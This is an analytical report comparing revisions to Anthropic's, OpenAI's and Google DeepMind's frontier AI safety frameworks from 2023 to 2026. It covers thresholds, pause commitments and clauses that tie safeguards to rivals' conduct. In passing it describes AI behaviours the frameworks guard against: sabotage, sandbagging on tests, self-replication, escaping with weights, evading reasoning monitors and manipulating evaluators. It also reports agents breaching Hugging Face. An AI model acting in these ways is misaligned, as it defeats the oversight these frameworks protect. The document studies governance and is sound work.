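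| Has the access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Describe abilities, monitoring and risk in published reports | A strong argument that the model will not sabotage in ways that raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Security research projects, central logs of AI development, alignment checks, better internal red-teaming, externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the model's own goals |

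Anthropic's own column and the industry column are nearly the same for known weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet both. They differ more at the higher thresholds. Under version 2.2, a model at AI R&D-5 required security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its weights. Version 3.0 puts that level of protection, roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, in the industry column. In its own column, Anthropic commits to researching better security but not to reaching any particular level.

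Anthropic also removed some thresholds. It dropped AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher test, along with the requirement to write a case about misaligned goals when a model passed it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below that threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, as well as cyberattacks, which had been on a list of abilities under investigation but had never had a formal threshold.

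Anthropic replaced fixed safeguards with requirements to plan and report. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These goals are "not hard commitments", but the company will grade itself on them and tries not to weaken a goal just because it is about to miss it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's public models and of any internal model that adds significant risk. They also explain why the company thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

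Anthropic must also disclose in a Risk Report when its reasoning depends on what other developers do. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because rivals would create most of that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, describe what it has done to seek regulation, and get explicit approval from both the board and the Trust. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

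### Why Anthropic said it made the change

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem, because what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

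In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said that thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the risk neither clearly low nor clearly high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave unclear results, partly because such studies take so long that a stronger model is available before they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but few people are persuaded when it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed.

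Anthropic also observed that governments had moved towards promoting AI competitiveness, and that safety had gained little ground at the federal level. Its last observation was that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its fifth security level, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have solved its problem quietly by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

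Holden Karnofsky, who described the original idea of if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, summarises his defence of it. He acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause as needed to keep risks low. He stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, and judges that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". The assessment also reports an argument that if declaring a threshold crossed would trigger enormous costs or a halt, the company has a reason not to declare it, and the public gets a misleading picture of the risk.

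Of these reasons, ambiguity gives the least support for dropping the pause. Under the old rule, an inconclusive test already counted against the model, and Anthropic says it took that precautionary approach in practice. Ambiguity therefore weakened the company's case to outsiders but didn't make the rule unworkable.

The point about incentives is valid, but it applies to every threshold that a developer both measures and bears the consequences of crossing. One remedy is to weaken the consequences. Another is to let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ultimately judge such arguments for the whole industry.

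The remaining argument, about collective action, does bear directly on the pause, but Anthropic changed its commitment before any pause had become necessary, based on a forecast of what its rivals would do. Revising early is more candid than waiting until the commitment requires a pause, when the company would appear to be abandoning it under pressure. But part of the original hope was that a pause by a leading developer would influence governments or competitors, and the early revision meant that nobody learned whether it would have.

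### Did an unconditional promise become conditional?

AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, accused Anthropic of turning an unconditional promise into a conditional one. Williams and Freund report a related complaint that the company let people believe its commitment was more binding than it was. Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy had always contained an escape clause. Comparing the versions of the policy settles much of this dispute, because the clause changed between the first version and the second.

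In version 1.0, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help in the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have qualified. To avoid a race to the bottom, a footnote on measuring risk also excluded rivals' language models from the comparison, so the catastrophic risk they posed could not make the same risk from Anthropic's models acceptable.

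Version 2.0 replaced this with a much wider exception, again in a footnote. In version 2.2's wording, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reason given is that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. This reasoning is close to what the 2023 footnote had ruled out. The changelog for version 2.0 lists the most notable changes at some length but does not mention the exception, and the policy still opened with the promise not to train or deploy.

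To see what version 3.0 then added, we can compare the duties that apply when a model has crossed the AI research threshold but Anthropic cannot yet put adequate safeguards in place.

| What rivals are doing | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly far behind | Pause | Pause | Delay, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| At the same level, all with strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
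| At the same level, some with weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, or lower the required safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Unclear | Pause | Pause | No duty to delay |

The critics are therefore right that the 2023 commitment was unconditional for nearly all practical purposes. But the commitment Anthropic replaced in 2026 had already been conditional for sixteen months, so they are only partly right about that one. The defenders are right that an escape clause existed, but it had "always" existed only if a clause about rogue states counts.

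Version 3.0 also reversed the default, as Williams and Freund point out. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The last row of the table matters most, because companies rarely know how well their competitors protect their models. That uncertainty used to be a reason to stop. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" that all its competitors are careful.

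The duty also applies only to models at the AI research threshold. For a model that could help an expert team design a novel weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but does not say it will stop if it cannot provide them. Williams and Freund note that it is now unclear what the company would do in that case.

Their overall assessment moved from negative to cautiously favourable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and actually stop, which would make it fall behind. It could keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They worry that reporting an unacceptable risk will provoke much less reaction than a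 halt would, and that the company still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

Anthropic could have kept an unconditional duty to pause if its ASL-3 protections failed, and made only the more ambitious protections conditional on what competitors do. The collective action argument would not have ruled this out, because it concerns safeguards that one company cannot afford or achieve alone, and Anthropic says the ASL-3 protections proved feasible at reasonable cost.

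### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic responded to part of the criticism by adding to version 3.1 that it might pause development or deployment even where its commitments about competitors did not require it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. Anthropic was already free to pause, and this language does not require it to.

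Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about that choice. This tightened the policy and partly meets the objection that compulsory review applied too rarely. Some of the reporting changes in version 3.4 loosened it. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance, but now has to share them with at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material. In version 3.0, it had relied on a large internal readership to object if the public version hid too much, so a smaller readership weakens that check. A report may also now describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. However, Anthropic must say publicly, in general terms, when it has redacted something.

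The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons changed in version 3.3. The old wording covered systems able to "significantly help threat actors" make weapons whose damage would go "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The new wording requires a system that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits the development of such weapons. The model would have to enable a well-funded team to complete the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. But the new wording lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19.

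Anthropic says the revised threshold more closely matches the threat it is worried about. The revision tightens the threshold for some models and relaxes it for others. The threshold now covers a model that could replace a top specialist in making a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 but no deadlier. It no longer covers a model that gives significant help with a far deadlier weapon but still leaves the team needing a specialist. The second kind of model seems likely to appear first, since models usually become helpful at a task before they can replace an expert at it. If so, the revision delays the point at which a model crosses the threshold, although the new wording is also more precise about what evaluators should look for.

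Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the old measure for its AI research threshold, which was two years' progress in one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace of AI progress. The second is harder, because twice the research effort does not usually bring twice the progress. Version 3.1 (2026) adopts the second meaning. It also counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic said on its website that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the changelog describes "some substantive changes" in this definition.

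Anthropic changed the baseline against which it measured progress. Version 3.0 compared progress with the average of 2018 to 2024, and version 3.1 compared it with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI were contributing little to its own development. Version 3.4 added the condition that progress must also be double the fastest sustained pace observed before AI contributed significantly.

In a hypothetical case, effective compute has long grown 35-fold a year and still does, but only because AI now performs much of the research. Without that help, growth would have dropped to fivefold a year. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, so the threshold is the square of the baseline growth rate. Under version 3.1, the model crosses the threshold because 35-fold growth exceeds 5², or 25-fold. Under version 3.4, growth must also reach 35², or about 1,200-fold, and the model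 falls far short. Version 3.0 had put the threshold at roughly that level, so the July revision undid a tightening that the April revision had introduced, perhaps unintentionally.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and if AI's contribution merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the steady pace may continue. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but a company whose models do most of its research faces oversight problems even when progress is steady. AI R&D-4 would have applied to that situation at the level of an entry-level researcher. Without it, the research threshold applies only once models can replace the whole research staff or progress doubles. Anything short of that falls under the sabotage threshold, for which Anthropic itself has committed to describe the risk in its reports.

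## How did OpenAI's thresholds change between 2023 and 2026?

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. It made most of its changes in that one revision, whereas Anthropic spread its changes over nine versions. OpenAI cut its risk levels from four to two, stopped tracking persuasion, and allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In May 2026 it added a separate document to meet legal duties in California and the EU. In August it announced another rewrite of the framework, which it does not appear to have published by early December.

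### Four levels, with a ceiling at medium

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and "model autonomy", which included AI research and a model's ability to copy itself or escape. OpenAI rated each one low, medium, high or critical. It called the thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. It also committed to look for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers it had not listed.

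The persuasion scale compared models with human persuaders. A model rated low was as persuasive as a poor article, and one rated medium matched typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. A model rated high matched a "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect elections, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, while a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level at almost no cost.

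OpenAI scored each model twice, first without safeguards, including in versions fine-tuned for misuse, and then on the same tests with safeguards in place. It could deploy a model only if every score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if those scores were all high or below. A high score covered abilities such as helping someone with introductory biology training make a weapon. OpenAI could still deploy a model with that ability if safeguards brought the score down to medium, and it noted that releasing the model only to trusted users might be enough.

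OpenAI promised to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, whereas Anthropic set the interval at a fourfold increase. OpenAI also promised independent audits of the scores, and it recommended safety drills at least once a year.

### From a score to a judgment

OpenAI (2025) announced in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments that it was refining its risk thresholds, and it released the new version on 15 April.

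| Rule | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Deployment | Risk with safeguards must be medium or below | Allowed at High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Risk with safeguards must be high or below | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Checking safeguards | Repeat the ability tests with safeguards on | Assess each safeguard and report on it |
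| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, and when effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of scores | Outside evaluation where OpenAI thinks a model warrants it |
| Rivals' conduct | No provision | May justify lower safeguards, on conditions |

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said its models had so far been too limited to cause severe harm, even without safeguards. It expected them to become capable of such harm soon, so safety would depend on effective safeguards. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, because training them to reason improved them without a very large new training run, and it wanted automated tests that could keep up with the releases.

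The deployment rule changed less than it seemed, because both versions allow OpenAI to release a dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a report for Fortune, Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after previously ruling out anything above medium. But the old ceiling applied to risk with safeguards in place, while the new High level describes ability without them. Zvi Mowshowitz called the new rule a "rather large retreat" but also "not a functional change" (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, 2025), and the second description fits the basic rule better.

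OpenAI did change how it decides whether safeguards are good enough. Under the 2023 method, a model that refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests in a test would get a reassuring score, even though an attacker who found a "jailbreak" (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the refusals) could still use its full ability. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, called that method "deeply confused" in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), and OpenAI itself now calls it flawed. Under the new method, the company identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm, chooses safeguards against each, and measures how well they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the resulting report, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

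This is a better way to examine safeguards, but it lacks a defined pass mark, which the old target of medium provided despite being badly measured. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never states how much assurance it needs before a risk counts as "sufficiently" minimised, so the rule commits the company to little.

OpenAI also dropped its commitments to independent audits, to a new test when effective compute more than doubles, and to testing versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. It now mentions fine-tuning as something to consider when it plans to release a model's weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised the loss of the fine-tuning tests as a quiet reduction in commitments. The change log lists the lower priority for safety drills but none of the three dropped commitments. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI had ignored its promises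 on audits and fine-tuning, and he considers the new wording on outside evaluation weaker but more honest.

The new text is stronger on models that OpenAI uses internally. In 2023 the company devoted one sentence to the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The 2025 version covers powerful agents that never leave the company, and it requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber abilities. Stein-Perlman considers this a major improvement, but he could not tell whether the requirement also depends on the model's ability to act alone for long periods. That ambiguity led to a public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A model that reaches High for self-improvement triggers only security controls. The subtitle of the newsletter version of his post calls the new framework "clearly better but underspecified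 and totally inadequate".

### Some thresholds rose and others fell

OpenAI rewrote the definitions of dangerous ability as well as the rules attached to them.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | An expert can make a new kind of threat, or someone with basic training can make a CBRN threat | Someone with basic training can make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with using 2021 tools | Narrower, but with a fixed baseline |
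| Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert can make a highly dangerous new threat, anyone can make a known one, or the model can complete the whole process with tools | The first and third of these, with automation limited to biological threats | Narrower |
| Cyber, High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets alone, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Probably wider |
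| Cyber, Critical | Exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and executes new attack strategies alone | The same, but in "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of all software | Wider |
| AI research, High | Does open-ended research tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Hard to compare |
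| AI research and autonomy, Critical | Survives and replicates alone, escapes with its weights, or does AI research fully autonomously | Is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up model generations fivefold for several months | Much narrower |

Mowshowitz judged the biological thresholds stronger and the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged. The wording doesn't fully support either judgment. OpenAI removed two ways for a model to reach the biological thresholds: helping an expert make a weak new threat, and letting anyone make a known one. But it compares models with the tools of 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as public resources come to include good AI models. If it did, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold because its predecessors were already dangerous.

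The change to the cyber threshold makes the Critical level easier to reach, because evaluators can test whether a model breaks into many important systems but could not plausibly show that it breaks into all software. OpenAI used the 2025 wording when it designated its model Astra as Critical in September 2026.

OpenAI relaxed its threshold for AI research the most. In 2023, a model counted as critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to halve the compute needed for a task. In 2025, the equivalent test became a superhuman research scientist, with a "lagging indicator" as a backstop. That indicator requires much faster progress for "several months", such as a gain as large as that from o1 to o3 in about four weeks instead of 20. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have gone through three such generations, or more than a year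 of progress at the 2024 pace, before the backstop applied. Mowshowitz thinks four is likelier, because each new model would help build the next. The backstop would therefore come far too late on its own, so much depends on whether evaluators recognise a superhuman researcher before then.

OpenAI moved the other autonomy risks to a new list of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. The list covers acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, replicating autonomously, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. In 2023, self-replication in the wild would have counted as critical, and OpenAI would have had to halt development until safeguards reduced the risk. In 2025, the listed "potential response" is to make replication a tracked category. OpenAI argued that the threat models were not mature enough. Mowshowitz disagreed,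 citing a recent benchmark that he read as showing models were close to replicating on their own.

### Why persuasion left the framework

OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, said OpenAI would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

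The argument works better for the lower levels of the old scale than for the critical level. Propaganda as persuasive as an opinion piece is an ordinary social problem, and even a swung election might not meet the definition of severe harm. But OpenAI had described persuasion at the critical level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which could surely meet it. The company could have kept that level and dropped the lower ones.

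Mowshowitz suspects that persuasion failed the last criterion on the assumption that people can correct its effects afterward. He counters that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of correcting them, or convince its evaluators that it was not very persuasive. He wanted OpenAI to at least keep persuasion as a research category.

Others defended the removal. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, which is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than helping with a weapon. Stein-Perlman agreed with the decision, though he was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

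If an ability is hard to test, that is a good reason not to attach strict duties to a threshold, but OpenAI can still study the ability under the framework. It kept nuclear weapons as a research category even though it believes nobody can study them fully without classified information, and it could have done the same with persuasion. Parts of the old persuasion category survived, since "long-range autonomy" includes successful social engineering and "undermining safeguards" includes deception, but neither covers a model's ability to change many people's beliefs.

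The Model Spec cannot replace a threshold, because it describes how a model should behave, not what it could do for someone who gets past its training. OpenAI reorganised the spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Models are supposed to help users make their own decisions, but no level of persuasive ability would stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

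### The clause about rivals

OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and three further conditions then apply:

- OpenAI must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
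- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that claim.

The reasoning for the clause is much the same as for the exception Anthropic adopted in October 2024. Anthropic's exception required the company to press for regulation, while OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the less protective company.

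Critics thought the clause invited a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Stein-Perlman considered the clause good on balance, because public conditions might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. He did not trust the company to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thought a promise to share evidence was better than none.

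The condition that a company must keep stronger safeguards than its competitor limits the race to weaken them. If two companies adopted the same clause, the one with weaker safeguards could not cite the other to justify lowering its own. But a careful company could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the most careless developer with a comparable model. Several companies could also each conclude that their own contribution to the risk was too small to matter, even if the total was large.

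Rivals' conduct can also affect a decision less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the public evidence about those companies' safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this routine judgment, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without formally adjusting its requirements or announcing that it had done so.

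### Tiers written for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it said applies its existing approach to specific legal obligations. The document serves as the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary that the EU's code of practice calls for. It covers the models that those laws cover, so their compute thresholds largely determine which models OpenAI must assess under it. The Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold.

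The legal document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, while the framework refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document's capability thresholds, however, are mostly similar to earlier ones.

| Risk | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | 2026 governance framework |
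|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Four levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, the top two close to High and Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | Four levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, the top two close to High and Critical |
| Nuclear and radiological | Four levels | Research only | Named, but Tiers 2 and 3 describe only biological and chemical threats |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Four levels | Self-improvement tracked, the rest research only | Three tiers, exploratory except on self-improvement |
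| Persuasion or manipulation | Four levels | Removed | Named, with no tiers |

OpenAI sets no tiers for "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, although it writes under that heading that "this risk tier" needs more research and may change substantially. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three kinds of risk but not for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand.

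OpenAI again names manipulation as a systemic risk, but it has not restored a threshold for persuasion. Its general rule against deploying models with unacceptable risk formally applies to manipulation. But without tiers or an estimate of the risk, the company has no stated point at which a model would be too manipulative to release. OpenAI attributes this gap to the "nascency" of the field, although in 2023 it had defined four levels of persuasion and sketched tests for them. The tests included measuring whether a model's writing changed political beliefs, increased donations or persuaded employees to give up their passwords.

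Loss of control has returned as a category, in more detail than before. A model reaches Tier 2 if it performs complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading control. These tiers restore graded descriptions of some abilities that OpenAI had moved to research categories in 2025. But the new document does not tie any tier to a particular safeguard or a halt in development. The Preparedness Framework still contains those requirements for cyberattacks, biology and self-improvement, but it has no equivalent for most of the loss-of-control tiers.

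### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just concluded that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, and in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new version was meant to combine monitoring, alignment and security requirements across both training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models could do and where they would operate. OpenAI also planned to involve outside organisations.

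The basic design of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, but OpenAI had already replaced most of the levels, definitions and rules by the time Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described most of the framework as dating from that year. The more important limitation was that the 2025 version focused on deployment. During development, it required security controls at the High level but broader safeguards only at Critical.

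OpenAI put several new requirements into practice without waiting for the rewrite. The August post describes three kinds:

- Monitoring is compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
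- Code that a model writes must run in stronger isolation from other systems, with tighter limits on internet access. The strictest controls apply to Astra and to all cyber-related work.
- For its most capable models, OpenAI applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and requires stronger evidence along the way that the model behaves as intended.

These requirements tighten OpenAI's rules. The monitoring rule uses a new kind of threshold, a comparison with a named model rather than a described danger or an amount of compute. Engineers can apply it before anyone has decided whether the new model is High or Critical. Monitoring takes considerable compute, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of the computation being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates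 it because the estimate covers only the monitored work, not all of OpenAI's computing.

By October, OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) added that frontier training should run without live internet access. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

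OpenAI has not published these changes as a new framework. In the 2025 text, it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it set out the safeguards for Astra in a post, *Path to Astra* (2026), and judged them sufficient under the existing text. Outsiders have to piece together the new requirements from several posts, and it is unclear which requirements OpenAI regards as lasting commitments.

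It is also unclear who would draft the new version. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The company has meanwhile proposed thresholds for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries that without shared thresholds, a careful company will fall behind careless ones. It suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The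 first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning and actions.

Perplexity is another way of expressing the "loss" that falls as training compute grows, so this proposal would bring capability thresholds closer to compute thresholds. Like training compute, perplexity is a single number that developers can calculate easily. Unlike a count of operations, it also reflects improvements in algorithms. But companies would have to agree on the test text and how to divide it into tokens, and a low perplexity does not show whether a model can build a weapon or manipulate a voter.

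## What did Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers change?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework three times, Meta has replaced its framework once, and xAI has rewritten and renamed its policy to fit new laws. Most of these revisions cover more kinds of risk than the originals. But Google DeepMind dropped its wording about pausing development, and it now considers how well other developers protect their models when judging whether its own safeguards are adequate.

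### What the Seoul commitments allowed

At an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would use its framework to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples. Companies could base thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

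The companies also kept the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", provided they published updates and gave reasons. This clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy. A company can therefore arguably soften even that promise if it publicly explains why. The commitments are voluntary, and revisions don't need outside approval.

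### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind had published its first framework four days before the summit. It is built around Critical Capability Levels, which describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in particular ways. The table shows these levels in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) and the three later versions.

| Risk | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
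|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Acquires resources and runs copies of itself | Dropped | None | None |
| Weapons | Helps non-experts make known biological threats, or experts make new ones | Helps low-resourced actors cause mass casualties; chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons added | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors cause severe harm | Same, with a lower level for "significant" harm |
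| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on weakly defended organisations, or helps amateurs make severe ones | Makes the first kind drastically cheaper, or cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Same |
| Manipulation | None | None | Changes beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe harm | Same |
| AI research | Triples algorithmic progress, or automates research | Doubles AI progress, or automates research | Has substantially accelerated progress, or can automate any Google AI research team | Same |
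| Undermining human control | None | Two levels, before and after monitoring stops working | Same, but "illustrative only" | First level kept in a new form, second dropped |

Google DeepMind relaxed its rules when it removed self-replication and automated attacks on weakly defended organisations from its framework. Version 2.0 also stopped covering experts who use a model to design new biological threats, though the "medium resourced" actors in version 3.0 may include some of them. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. This is a reasonable explanation for the cyber change, since people with limited skills could already attack weakly defended organisations. It is a weaker explanation for removing self-replication, which Google DeepMind had described in 2024 as posing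 large and unpredictable risks.

The new levels for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and for manipulation tighten the framework. Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so cause additional severe harm. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and recommends only modest security for it, because such harm develops slowly and society can defend itself. But it applies the same release conditions as for weapons and cyberattacks.

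The first AI research level fell from a threefold to a twofold speed-up, which looks like a tightening but is closer to a clarification. Version 1.0 gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as its example, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) gave a doubling of AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. Anthropic's estimates of 4.2-fold growth a year from more computation and 2.8-fold from better algorithms multiply to about 12-fold. If algorithms improved three times as fast, the yearly gain would be

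4.2 × 2.8³ ≈ 92-fold,

or about 1.8 years of progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's threefold gain from post-training, and tripling its pace as well, gives about 2.2 years. The two examples therefore describe nearly the same speed-up.

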